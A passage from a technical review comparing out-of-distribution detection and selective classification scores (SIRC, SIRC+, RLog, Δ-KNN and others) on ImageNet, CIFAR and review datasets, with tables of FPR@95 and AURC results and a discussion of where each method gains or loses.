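No certificate from ID data covers inputs from new classes, so an operator has to rely on tests with stand-in images. Xia and Bouganis ran such tests for SIRC and SIRC+ on five convolutional networks with designs from 2016 to 2020, and published the results in 2022 and 2024. They tested no vision transformers. Shin and Kim later tested SIRC on transformers, but their results concern covariate shift.

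### The test images

For the main experiments, Xia and Bouganis trained three networks on ImageNet-200: ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 (a small network for devices with little computing power) and DenseNet-121. They trained each one five times with different random seeds. For OOD inputs they used ten sets of images, which differ greatly in how unfamiliar they look:

- Four sets contain ordinary photographs. Near-ImageNet-200 has classes that closely resemble the training classes, Caltech-45 has objects, OpenImage-O has assorted subjects and iNaturalist has nature photographs.
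- Five sets look nothing like the training data. They contain close-ups of textures, satellite images of Rio de Janeiro (SpaceNet), frames from colonoscopy videos, microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue, and random noise.
- ImageNet-O contains photographs that its makers selected, with the help of a trained ResNet, to be hard to detect.

Xia and Bouganis left out several datasets that earlier benchmarks had used because they found images of the training classes in them. Such images would count as out-of-distribution even when the network labelled them correctly.

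The table gives ResNet-50 results as FPR@95 in percent, so lower is better. The primary score is negative entropy throughout. The ± figures are two standard deviations over the five training runs.

| Inputs to reject | Entropy alone | SIRC, feature norm | SIRC, Residual | SIRC, KNN | SIRC+, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ID | 54.1 ± 2.9 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.0 ± 2.8 |
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 59.7 ± 3.7 |
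| Caltech-45 | 37.2 ± 2.6 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 34.7 | 34.1 ± 3.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 40.1 ± 3.9 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 33.0 ± 4.1 |
| iNaturalist | 28.0 ± 3.2 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 24.9 ± 2.5 |
| Textures | 30.8 ± 3.7 | 27.4 | 15.7 | 16.9 | 10.9 ± 1.0 |
| SpaceNet | 16.4 ± 3.9 | 14.7 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 9.6 ± 3.1 |
| Colonoscopy | 17.6 ± 4.6 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 14.9 | 15.1 ± 3.4 |
| Colorectal tissue | 23.4 ± 14.6 | 18.7 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 10.6 ± 12.9 |
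| Noise | 51.6 ± 19.7 | 45.8 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 1.6 ± 5.0 |
| ImageNet-O | 57.0 ± 1.7 | 56.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 47.8 ± 3.0 |
| Mean of the ten OOD sets | 36.1 | 33.7 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 24.7 |

On average, SIRC+ lets through 24.7% of OOD images, compared with 36.1% for entropy alone. It also accepts slightly more misclassified ID images.

### Where the average gain comes from

The noise images account for about 44% of the average gain. Without them, the gain is 7.0 points instead of 11.3, with the mean falling from 34.3% to 27.3%. Xia and Bouganis generated these images with random pixel values, contrast and resolution, and enlarged those that were too small. A faulty camera might produce similar images, but few operators would expect them to make up a tenth of their unfamiliar inputs.

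Textures and colorectal tissue account for most of the remaining gain. For the four sets of ordinary photographs, the mean falls only from 40.9% to 37.9%, and the result on one of them, Near-ImageNet-200, gets slightly worse. Its images have fairly ordinary features, so the secondary scores mostly add random variation to their rank.

The average also depends on which sets it includes. The 2022 version of the study, by Xia and Bouganis, had no satellite images, and entropy's mean over the other nine sets was 38.2%. Adding the satellite set, which is easy, lowered the mean by about two points. Each set has equal weight in the mean, although ImageNet-O has 2,000 images and OpenImage-O has 17,632. The 12,312 colonoscopy frames come from only 30 videos, so they are far from independent.

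The noise images also affect the choice of a single secondary score. Residual and KNN have almost the same mean over all ten sets, but 61% of Residual's gain comes from the noise images. Over the other nine sets, Residual lowers the mean by 3.3 points and KNN by 4.8. KNN would be the better choice for an operator who doesn't expect images like noise.

SIRC+, which combines all three secondary scores, gives better results than SIRC with any one of them on eight of the ten sets. The exceptions are the colonoscopy frames, where SIRC with KNN is marginally better, and Near-ImageNet-200, where SIRC+ has the worst result of the five methods. Part of the benefit of SIRC+ is that it protects against choosing a poor secondary score. For example, Residual doesn't improve results on the nature photographs, but the feature norm and KNN do.

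### Scores that do better on particular sets

Some simpler scores reject more images of certain kinds than SIRC+ does. KNN alone accepts 9.2% of the texture images, compared with 10.9% for SIRC+, and 2.9% of the colorectal images, compared with 10.6%. It also does slightly better on noise. SIRC+ still accepts some of these images because a low KNN score has little effect when the network is very confident.

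KNN does worse elsewhere, accepting most of the nature photographs, 89% of Near-ImageNet-200 and 88% of wrong ID answers. Similarly, ViM beats SIRC+ on textures, colorectal tissue, noise and ImageNet-O, but accepts 57% of the nature photographs and far more wrong ID answers. Energy alone is slightly ahead of SIRC+ on satellite images and colonoscopy frames, and clearly ahead on colorectal tissue.

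An operator who could predict which kind of unfamiliar image will arrive might therefore choose one of these scores. Xia and Bouganis assume that operators can't predict this. They argue that researchers should test detectors on a wider range of shifts than usual, because a detector's design may suit only some kinds of image.

### Variation between training runs

The same network trained with a different random seed can give very different results on some OOD sets. With entropy alone, the share of noise images accepted has a standard deviation of about 10 points over the five ResNet-50 runs. On MobileNetV2 the mean is 19.4% and the standard deviation about 15 points, so some runs must reject nearly all the noise while others accept a large share of it. Results on the colorectal images also vary widely. Testing one trained network on either set would therefore be a poor guide to how a network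 trained with another seed will perform.

On ResNet-50, the two-standard-deviation ranges for entropy and SIRC+ overlap for seven of the ten sets and are clearly separate only for textures, noise and ImageNet-O. The overlap makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because both scores use the same five networks, and a network that does badly with one may do badly with the other. Xia and Bouganis do not report the difference between the two scores for each network.

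Agreement between networks is better evidence. SIRC+ accepted fewer images than entropy on every OOD set except Near-ImageNet-200, for every network in the study. On Near-ImageNet-200, it accepted 0.4 to 1.8 points more for all three networks that Xia and Bouganis tested there.

Xia and Bouganis tried MSP, negative entropy and DOCTOR (the length of the vector of softmax probabilities) as primary scores on each of the five networks. In all 15 combinations, SIRC+ accepted a larger share of wrong ID answers than the primary score alone. The increase was usually below 3.5 percentage points and was only 0.4 points for entropy on MobileNetV2, but with DOCTOR on the BiT network described below, the share rose from 64.5% to 71.0%. Xia and Bouganis advise operators to measure this increase on validation images before deployment, which is possible because it requires only ID data.

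### Comparing five networks

The other two networks, a ResNetV2-101 from Google's Big Transfer project (BiT) and a second DenseNet-121, came already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Xia and Bouganis tested one copy of each on eight OOD sets. They omitted Near-ImageNet-200 and Caltech-45 because these contain classes the two networks had learned.

In the table, each cell gives two FPR@95 figures: the percentage of wrong ID answers accepted, then the mean percentage of OOD images accepted.

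| Network | MSP alone | SIRC+ with MSP | Entropy alone | SIRC+ with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.1 / 41.3 | 52.8 / 27.8 | 54.1 / 36.1 | 55.0 / 24.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 55.1 / 38.6 | 55.9 / 29.6 | 58.5 / 34.6 | 58.9 / 27.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.8 / 38.8 | 53.3 / 28.7 | 53.4 / 32.7 | 55.4 / 24.9 |
| BiT, 1,000 classes | 61.9 / 38.8 | 64.5 / 20.2 | 69.1 / 38.2 | 70.4 / 20.7 |
| DenseNet-121, 1,000 classes | 62.7 / 34.5 | 64.7 / 23.9 | 66.8 / 28.0 | 68.9 / 20.8 |

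SIRC+ reduces the mean share of OOD images accepted on every network, whichever primary score it starts from. Switching from entropy to SIRC+ lowers that share by between 7.2 points (MobileNetV2) and 17.5 points (BiT). The BiT gain also depends less on noise, which accounts for only about 6% of it. Texture images contribute the most, with the share accepted falling from 54.9% to 8.0%.

Part of the difference between plain MSP and SIRC+ with entropy comes from the switch to entropy rather than from the features. On ResNet-50, that switch accounts for about a third of the fall in accepted OOD images and two thirds of the rise in accepted errors. Using plain MSP as the only baseline for SIRC+ therefore overstates how much the secondary scores contribute.

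On BiT, entropy is a worse starting point than MSP. It accepts 7 points more of the wrong ID answers and is almost no better on OOD images. SIRC+ does better on both wrong ID answers and OOD images when it starts from MSP. The second network with 1,000 classes also has a fairly large gap between MSP and entropy on wrong answers. Entropy depends partly on how the network spreads small amounts of probability over unlikely classes, which may matter more with 1,000 classes.

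The next table shows how the usefulness of each secondary score varies with the network. Each cell gives the score's mean AUROC (×100) on OOD images when used alone, followed by the drop in mean FPR@95, in points, when SIRC combines the score with entropy.

| Network | Feature norm | Residual | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2 / 2.3 | 58.4 / 7.6 | 90.2 / 7.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.2 / 3.7 | 40.4 / 1.7 | 87.6 / 4.5 |
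| DenseNet-121 | 63.8 / 1.5 | 70.5 / 6.2 | 90.1 / 5.1 |
| BiT, 1,000 classes | 69.8 / 4.4 | 87.0 / 15.2 | 90.3 / 11.9 |
| DenseNet-121, 1,000 classes | 79.1 / 2.2 | 73.4 / 3.8 | 86.3 / 4.4 |

KNN is the most dependable of the three. Its AUROC is between 86 and 91 on every network, and it always gives the largest or second-largest gain. Residual varies much more. On MobileNetV2 it ranks OOD images above correct ID images more often than not, while on BiT it gives the largest gain in the table. SIRC limits the damage on MobileNetV2 and still gains a little from the few sets on which Residual works.

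Xia and Bouganis offer a tentative explanation for BiT's results. Its designers trained it with weight standardisation and group normalisation, two techniques that control the scale of weights and activations, whereas most networks use batch normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues had found that Gaussian models of the features detect OOD inputs better if training limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Xia and Bouganis suggest that BiT's training may have a similar effect, but they did not test this by training the same network with each kind of normalisation.

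BiT also differs from the three main networks in ways that include its depth, its larger input images and the number of classes. The number of classes probably doesn't explain the variation in Residual's performance, because on the eight OOD sets that all five networks share, Residual's mean AUROC is 75.6 for the DenseNet-121 with 200 classes and 73.4 for the one with 1,000. The size of the main subspace doesn't explain it either, because Xia and Bouganis used 512 dimensions for both MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, on which Residual performs very differently. An operator can't predict from these results whether Residual will work on a new architecture.

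ImageNet-O images remain hard to reject on both 1,000-class networks. MSP accepts 89% of them on BiT and 94% on DenseNet-121, and SIRC+ with entropy still accepts 73% and 85%. KNN alone accepts fewer, 66% on both networks, but it also accepts about 95% of wrong answers on in-distribution images.

### How the best score depends on α and β

Whether SIRC+ is worth its cost on ordinary errors depends on α, the share of inputs that are ID, and on β, the relative cost of an accepted ID error. Let e be the error rate on ID inputs. Suppose that, compared with MSP, a new score accepts a further share Δ_wrong of wrong ID answers but a share Δ_OOD fewer of the OOD inputs. If both scores keep 95% of correct ID inputs, the new one has the lower total cost when

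(1 − α)(1 − β) · Δ_OOD > αβe · Δ_wrong

On ResNet-50, e is 0.19. SIRC+ with entropy accepts 2.9 percentage points more of the wrong answers than MSP, or 54 more errors per 10,000 ID inputs. It accepts 16.6 points fewer of the OOD inputs, so about 330 OOD inputs offset the additional errors. If accepting an OOD input is as bad as accepting a wrong answer, SIRC+ does better than MSP once more than 3.2% of all inputs are OOD.

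The table gives this break-even share for several scores, calculated from the ResNet-50 results at β = 0.5. The close sets are the four sets of ordinary photographs. The far sets are textures, satellite images, colonoscopy, colorectal tissue and noise.

| Score compared with MSP | All ten sets | Close sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRC+ with MSP | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| SIRC+ with entropy | 3.2% | 7.3% | 2.1% |
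| Entropy alone | 6.5% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Energy | 28% | never | 15% |
| ViM | 47% | never | 20% |

The smallest of these percentages are imprecise because they depend on differences of less than a point in the acceptance of wrong answers, well within the variation between runs. But the gap between the SIRC+ rows and the last two rows is large. Energy and ViM accept so many more wrong answers that they do better than MSP only when a sizeable part of the stream is OOD, and on the close sets they also accept more OOD images than MSP.

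These figures change considerably with the relative harm of the two kinds of error. If an ordinary error is nine times as harmful as answering an OOD input (β = 0.9), the break-even share over all ten sets rises to 8% for SIRC+ with MSP and 23% for SIRC+ with entropy. If answering an OOD input is nine times as harmful as an ordinary error (β = 0.1), the break-even share is only 9% even for ViM.

Xia and Bouganis varied α and β one at a time, holding the other at 0.5. They measured the risk both at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct ID inputs and averaged over thresholds. MSP was best when α or β was close to 1, where ordinary errors dominated the risk. SIRC with entropy and Residual did worse than MSP only in this region. Energy and ViM were worse than MSP for most values, except on the far sets at lower α. SIRC+ improved on SIRC, mainly on the far sets. The pattern was similar for all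 three networks with 200 classes.

The difference in overall error rate can be modest when OOD inputs are uncommon. Suppose 10% of inputs are OOD and come equally from the ten sets. Without abstention, 27.1% of ResNet-50's answers would be wrong. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct ID inputs, the error rate is 15.9% with MSP and 14.6% with either version of SIRC+. If half of inputs are OOD, the error rate is 40.0% with MSP, 33.0% with SIRC+ using MSP, and 31.4% with SIRC+ using entropy.

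### Comparisons with the plug-in rule

Narasimhan and colleagues compared SIRC with their black-box estimator on two networks, a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 and a pretrained BiT ResNet-101 for ImageNet. Half of the test inputs were OOD, and they penalized answering an OOD input three times as heavily as an ordinary error. They gave the estimator the true share of ID inputs, although they found that a wrong value did little harm.

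The table gives the mean area under the risk-coverage curve over the OOD sets, so lower is better.

| Score | CIFAR-100, six OOD sets | ImageNet, eight OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.340 | 0.233 |
| SIRC with feature norm | 0.326 | 0.232 |
| SIRC with Residual | 0.319 | 0.209 |
| Black-box estimator with feature norm | 0.285 | 0.273 |
| Black-box estimator with Residual | 0.283 | 0.208 |

On CIFAR-100, the black-box estimator beats SIRC with the same secondary score on nearly every OOD set. On ImageNet, SIRC is much better with the feature norm, and the two rules tie on average with Residual, where the estimator wins on five sets and loses on three. On the five, SIRC lowers the area under the curve by an average of 0.038 relative to MSP, and the estimator lowers it by 0.060. On the other three, SIRC makes no difference, while the estimator raises it by 0.032. The estimator's results therefore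 depend more than SIRC's on how well the secondary score works on a given set.

The test conditions favour a rule that penalises unusual features heavily. With these costs and proportions, the optimal rule gives the density ratio a weight of 3, whereas SIRC's usual settings corresponded to a weight of only 0.082 in the earlier example with normally distributed scores. SIRC would probably have come closer on CIFAR-100 if Narasimhan and colleagues had adjusted its a and b to the high share of OOD inputs. The comparison could look quite different if that share were small.

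Both research groups tested SIRC with MSP and Residual on a pretrained BiT network, but their results for texture images disagree, which makes these numbers harder to rely on. In Xia and Bouganis's test, adding Residual reduced the share of texture images accepted from 51.9% to 10.0%. Such a large reduction should have lowered the area under the curve substantially, but in the test by Narasimhan and colleagues, adding Residual left it almost unchanged, at 0.219 against 0.220. The groups may have prepared the images or calculated the residual differently. Their results for colorectal tissue agree, with a clear improvement in both studies.

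The other inconsistency is within the paper by Narasimhan and colleagues. For the black-box estimator with the feature norm on CIFAR-100, the main results give 0.318 when the OOD images are scene photographs, but an appendix table gives 0.210 for what appears to be the same test. For assorted web photographs, the values are 0.334 and 0.222. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Access to OOD data mattered more than the choice of rule. On CIFAR-100, when the unlabelled training mix contained OOD images from the same collection as the test set, the loss-based estimator averaged 0.215 over the six OOD sets. A detector trained with a similar loss averaged 0.231 when it rejected inputs by its OOD output alone, without MSP. Both averages are much better than that of any score in the table. The ImageNet results of Franc and colleagues, described earlier, fit the same pattern.

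## Results when the classes stay the same but the inputs change

### Detecting the shift is not enough

Rejecting an unfamiliar input always avoids a wrong answer under a new-class shift, but under a covariate shift it may waste coverage, because the classifier may have labeled the input correctly.

Suppose a classifier receives 100 photographs and 100 paintings of pets. It labels 90 photographs and 70 paintings correctly, and the system must answer half of the inputs. A distance score ranks every photograph above every painting but does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. MSP changes little under the shift but ranks right answers above wrong ones fairly well in both groups.

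| Score | Photographs accepted | Paintings accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| MSP | 60 | 40 | 5 | 5% |

The distance score detects the shift perfectly (AUROC of 1), but its selective risk is twice that of MSP. It rejects 70 correctly labelled paintings along with the 30 misclassified ones, so it must accept all 10 misclassified photographs to reach the required coverage. A combined rule also has a risk of 10% at 50% coverage if it penalises distance heavily enough to rank every painting below every photograph, however well MSP orders the photographs.

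Distance is still useful if a painting is less likely to be labelled correctly than a photograph with the same MSP. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of photographs and 85% of paintings with an MSP of 0.9, and on 85% of photographs with an MSP of 0.7. The distance penalty should then give a painting with an MSP of 0.9 the same rank as a photograph with an MSP of 0.7. A larger penalty would reject good answers, and a smaller one would accept too many bad ones. The right penalty depends on how much accuracy falls between photographs and paintings with the same MSP, which can't be worked out from the mean and standard deviation of a distance score.

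Liang and colleagues found a similar conflict in a real test, although with new classes. They mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-O and classified them with EVA. ViM separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.77 for RLog, the gap between the two largest logits. But as the threshold rose, selective risk increased with ViM and fell with RLog. ViM was worse than RLog at separating right from wrong answers on the ImageNet photographs, which made up 96% of the inputs.

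### How often other scores beat MSP

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores on a wider range of shifts than earlier studies had used. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, includes:

- image corruptions such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity
- tissue images from a new hospital (CAMELYON) and wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam)
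- new subtypes of a known class, such as a breed of ape that was absent from training
- new classes.

The experiments used small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and the results are usually averages over five training runs. The table shows the number of the transformer's test sets on which each score had a lower AURC than MSP. The dropout version of MSP averages the softmax outputs of 50 passes through the network, each with random units switched off.

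| Score | No shift (6 sets) | Covariate shift (6 sets) | New classes (11 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| MSP with dropout | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Mahalanobis beat MSP on most new-class sets but on none of the covariate shifts. Its AURC, an average error rate, was 17.0% for the new cameras, against 7.1% for MSP, and 9.5% for the new hospital, against 6.3%. The new-class tests also suit OOD detectors because Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified in-distribution images from them, so a score was not penalized for giving such images high confidence.

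Results also varied with the network. On the convolutional networks, the dropout version beat plain MSP on five of the six covariate shifts. Part of that gain comes from the classifier itself, since dropout changes its predictions as well as its confidence.

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method they tested beats a simple softmax score across realistic kinds of failure. But none of those methods added a feature distance to a softmax score, so their benchmark does not show whether combining the two would help.

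Their study also found that many comparisons with MSP are flawed because 32-bit arithmetic can round high MSP values to exactly 1, creating ties. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC of MSP on the transformer from 0.859 to 0.949 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.889 to 0.944 on a set of ImageNet photographs. A weighted sum of MSP and a second score breaks these ties, so it may appear to add information when it only corrects a rounding error. RLog avoids the problem because it uses the logits directly.

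### One logit margin instead of a combination

Liang and colleagues look for a better single score. Besides RLog, they propose a similar score called the geometric margin. It divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector, which gives the distance from the features to that class's boundary, and then takes the gap between the two largest distances.

Liang and colleagues expect such margins to work under moderate covariate shift because a small change in an input usually causes an error only if the input was already close to a decision boundary. To illustrate this, they drew points from four overlapping classes in a plane and displaced them at random. With small displacements, most of the new errors lay near a boundary, and the margin had the lowest selective risk. With displacements four times as large, the classes were thoroughly mixed, and the margin lost its advantage at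 high coverage. They consider this case less important because few people would deploy a classifier that performs so badly.

They then tested ten scores on trained networks. For ImageNet, they added 19 types of corruption at medium severity to the ordinary photographs. They also used wildlife photographs from old and new camera locations, and Amazon product reviews by old and new reviewers. Each table cell gives the average selective risk in percent, first over coverage levels up to 10% and then over all coverage levels.

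| Score | ImageNet, EVA | ImageNet, ConvNeXt | Wildlife cameras | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.5 / 5.9 | 3.7 / 8.7 | 1.4 / 10.1 | 1.9 / 14.0 |
| RLog | 0.2 / 4.8 | 0.3 / 8.2 | 1.8 / 10.0 | 1.8 / 14.2 |
| SIRC | 3.7 / 5.8 | 3.4 / 8.6 | 1.4 / 9.9 | 1.9 / 13.9 |
| KNN | 1.2 / 6.8 | 1.3 / 10.6 | 8.2 / 10.7 | 16.1 / 20.1 |
| ViM | 5.3 / 10.4 | 16.2 / 14.3 | 7.0 / 12.2 | 3.6 / 16.7 |

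RLog's advantage on ImageNet is greatest at low coverage. When EVA answers only the tenth of inputs it is most confident about, MSP accepts about 19 times as many errors as RLog. This matters to an operator who wants only very safe answers, but RLog does not have this advantage on the wildlife photographs or the reviews. The geometric margin performs almost the same as RLog.

SIRC has the lowest AURC of the ten scores on the wildlife photographs. It is better than MSP on all four tests, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points, so on ImageNet an operator would gain much more by switching from MSP to RLog than by adding a feature score through SIRC.

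RLog compares less well with the other scores when the shifted inputs belong to new classes. With EVA and OpenImage-O, the AURC was 10.8% for KNN, 11.7% for RLog, 12.6% for MSP and 13.7% for SIRC. On ConvNeXt, MSP (11.4%) was slightly better than RLog (11.8%). In Liang and colleagues' test with both kinds of shift, RLog did much better than KNN and MSP on EVA. But that test used 950,000 corrupted photographs and only about 17,000 from new classes, so it mostly measures performance under corruption.

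SelectiveNet is a network trained with a built-in abstention score. On CIFAR-10 this score did about as well as RLog, and on ImageNet it did worse than RLog, MSP and SIRC. Training a network to abstain therefore gave no advantage over computing a score after training.

### Adding a distance to the margin

Heng and Soh tested whether a distance score can improve on RLog. Their Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN scores, described earlier, compare an input's distances to correctly and incorrectly classified training examples. They used four finished models:

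- CLIP, in a large version that its makers trained on filtered web images and captions. It has had no training specific to ImageNet.
- EVA, a large vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet.
- ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet. It tests whether the gains depend on very large training sets.
- DistilBERT, a small language model that assigns star ratings to Amazon product reviews.

The CLIP tests used ImageNet mixed with each of six shifted sets: ImageNet-R (renditions), ImageNet-A (hard photographs), ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions), ImageNetV2 (newer photographs), ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-C (corruptions at the highest severity). The EVA and ResNet-50 tests used only the last three, which cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

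The table gives the normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For the image models, it is the mean over plain ImageNet and its mixes with ImageNetV2, sketches and corruptions. SIRC combines MSP with the feature norm.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | DistilBERT, shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.226 | 0.401 |
| Energy | 1.09 | 0.573 | 0.448 | 0.428 |
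| RLog | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.410 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.619 | 0.284 | 0.977 | 0.750 |
| KNN | 0.567 | 0.282 | 0.940 | 0.711 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.263 | 0.180 | 0.380 | 0.422 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.235 | 0.188 | 0.521 | 0.412 |
| Δ-MDS with RLog | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.401 |
| Δ-KNN with RLog | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.202 | 0.394 |
| SIRC | 0.913 | 0.295 | 0.718 | 0.403 |

On each image model, the best combination beats every individual score on average. Combinations with Δ-KNN work better on CLIP, and those with Δ-MDS work better on the two image classifiers. Heng and Soh attribute this difference to training. Training a softmax classifier tends to produce features that are roughly normally distributed within each class, as Δ-MDS assumes, while CLIP's training on image-caption pairs does not.

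How well a distance score works alone depends heavily on the network. On CLIP, Δ-KNN matches RLog. On ResNet-50, it is far worse than RLog, and ordinary KNN is barely better than chance. When the test set includes sketches, Mahalanobis reaches 1.19 on ResNet-50, which is worse than random ranking. This would happen if many sketches, which the network often gets wrong, lie closer to the class means than ordinary photographs do. Even so, combining either Δ score with RLog slightly improves on RLog alone on this network.

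### Where the combination wins, ties and loses

Δ-KNN with RLog beats RLog alone on all seven image tests for CLIP and all four each for EVA and ResNet-50. Δ-MDS with RLog also beats RLog alone on all eight EVA and ResNet-50 tests. On CLIP, it wins on five tests, nearly ties on ImageNet-A (0.109 against 0.108 for RLog alone) and loses on the renditions test (0.175 against 0.122).

However, RLog is not always the best single score. For ResNet-50 on sketches, MSP had 0.196 and the better combination had 0.215. Heng and Soh say their methods outperform all baselines on this network, which is true on average but not for sketches.

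The same thing happens with the reviews, where MSP beats RLog, and Δ-MDS with RLog only ties with MSP. When Heng and Soh combined Δ-MDS with MSP instead, the normalised AURC fell to 0.387, the best result in that test. They recommend combining the best logit score with the best distance score. An operator can choose these on labelled validation data, but for sketches and ResNet-50 the operator would have chosen the wrong logit score this way, because RLog beats MSP on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

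How the gain varies with the shift depends on the model. On EVA, adding Δ-MDS to RLog lowers the normalised AURC by 0.006 on plain ImageNet and by 0.025 with sketches. On CLIP, adding Δ-KNN lowers it by 0.059 on plain ImageNet but only 0.007 with renditions. On ResNet-50, Δ-MDS lowers it by 0.010 to 0.013 on every set. The distances therefore help predict correctness in general, and the shift makes them clearly more useful only on EVA.

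Many of these differences are small, and each result comes from a single trained network. The mixed test sets also overlap. ImageNetV2 has only 10,000 images, so ordinary ImageNet photographs make up five sixths of the mix of ImageNet and ImageNetV2. A better result on that mix therefore adds little evidence beyond a better result on ImageNet alone.

### How much of the gain comes from combining

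Comparing MSP with a combination that uses RLog mixes two changes, so the next table separates them. It shows how much the normalised AURC falls when an operator replaces MSP with the better logit score, and how much further it falls when the operator also adds a distance.

| Model | Replacing MSP with the better logit score | Adding the best distance score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.240 | 0.052 |
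| EVA | 0.092 | 0.015 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| DistilBERT | 0 (MSP is already better) | 0.014 |

On CLIP and EVA, more than four fifths of the improvement comes from switching to RLog, which needs no training data and almost no computation. This supports Liang and colleagues' case for a single margin. Heng and Soh's AURCs for EVA on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 2.3% for RLog and 3.3% for MSP, are also close to the 2.4% and 3.4% that Liang and colleagues report.

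Adding a distance score to the margin lowers the average AURC further. On CLIP, Δ-KNN lowers it from 7.4% to 6.4%, which may justify storing features. On EVA, Δ-MDS lowers it from 4.1% to 3.9%. Liang and colleagues never tested their margin together with a distance, so their results do not contradict these gains.

The choice of classifier can matter more than either step. EVA with plain MSP has an average AURC of 5.4%, which is lower than CLIP's average with the best combination.

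Tests of other pairs suggest that a combination needs two different kinds of score. The table gives the average AURC over the seven CLIP tests.

| Scores | AURC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 8.4% |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9% |
| RLog | 5.7% |
| Δ-MDS with Δ-KNN | 6.2% |
| MSP with RLog | 5.6% |
| Δ-KNN with MSP | 5.6% |
| Δ-KNN with RLog | 5.0% |

Combining two distance scores works worse than using Δ-KNN alone, and combining two logit scores works barely better than using RLog alone. Δ-KNN combined with MSP looks much better than MSP alone, but RLog alone does almost as well.

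Heng and Soh did not combine RLog with the ordinary KNN or Mahalanobis score. Unlike those scores, their Δ scores use which training examples the classifier got wrong. On CLIP, this information alone reduces the normalised AURC of the KNN score from 0.567 to 0.235. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a plain distance would also improve RLog or whether the labelled errors are essential.

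Δ-KNN with RLog also performs worse with less labelled data. On ImageNet, its AURC is 4.0% when CLIP's distances use all the training images and 4.2% when they use a tenth of them. With 0.1% of the images, or about one per class, its AURC is 4.8%, the same as for RLog alone.

Heng and Soh found that the combination was not very sensitive to λ, the weight on RLog, or to k above about 25. An operator still has to set λ separately for each model. For Δ-KNN with RLog, Heng and Soh used a λ of 10 on CLIP and 0.5 on EVA, probably because CLIP's logits have a small scale.

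### Conflicting results for SIRC

On EVA, SIRC is the second worst of the ten scores in the main table, ahead of only Energy. On CLIP and ResNet-50 it is far worse than MSP. Covariate shift cannot be the cause, because with ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs the normalised AURC was already 0.648 for SIRC and 0.248 for MSP.

Small logits may explain SIRC's result on CLIP, but they do not explain this one. They would make MSP and the largest logit rank inputs almost identically, but on ResNet-50 the two differed clearly, at 0.248 and 0.379.

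With the usual settings, ordinary feature norms hardly change the MSP ranking, as shown earlier, so SIRC's formula should not cause such a large loss. This baseline more likely has a fault, such as a mean and standard deviation calculated from features on a different scale. The norms could then all lie far below a, where they strongly affect the SIRC score.

Other results are also closer to what the formula implies. SIRC performed much like the softmax score alone in tests by Liang and colleagues, and in tests on ResNet-50 by Shin and Kim and by Xia and Bouganis. The large losses on CLIP and ResNet-50 are therefore weak evidence against SIRC, but none of these studies found that it helped much under covariate shift.

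### The same scores on new classes

Heng and Soh also mixed ImageNet with four sets of new classes: ImageNet-O, iNaturalist, and scene photographs from the SUN and Places collections. The table gives the average AURC. For the last two rows, they used Δ-KNN on CLIP and Δ-MDS on EVA.

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| RLog | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| KNN | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| SIRC | 28.4% | 9.0% |
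| Δ score | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| Δ score with RLog | 8.3% | 5.8% |

The Δ scores work well here, although their theory does not guarantee that they reject new classes. On CLIP, adding RLog improves Δ-KNN on all four sets. On EVA, adding RLog to Δ-MDS helps on ImageNet-O, makes no difference on iNaturalist and slightly worsens results on the other two, so the average barely changes.

The paper's normalised figures, which show a much larger loss for the combination on EVA (0.176 against 0.137), cannot be right. On ImageNet-O, the combination has a lower AURC than Δ-MDS but a higher normalised AURC, which is impossible with the same classifier and test images because normalised AURC rises with AURC. Recalculating the normalised figures from the AURC values gives 0.138, practically a tie.

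### Later studies of corruptions, hospitals and text

Shin and Kim's evaluation of CANARY, described earlier, is the broadest test of a combined rule on corruptions. Besides its small gains in AUROC, CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of 385 cases when they measured how far AURC was above the lowest possible value for each classifier. They report the largest gains on natural shifts, including ObjectNet, rather than on artificial corruptions. All these gains are relative to MSP, so they do not show how much the distance would add to RLog.

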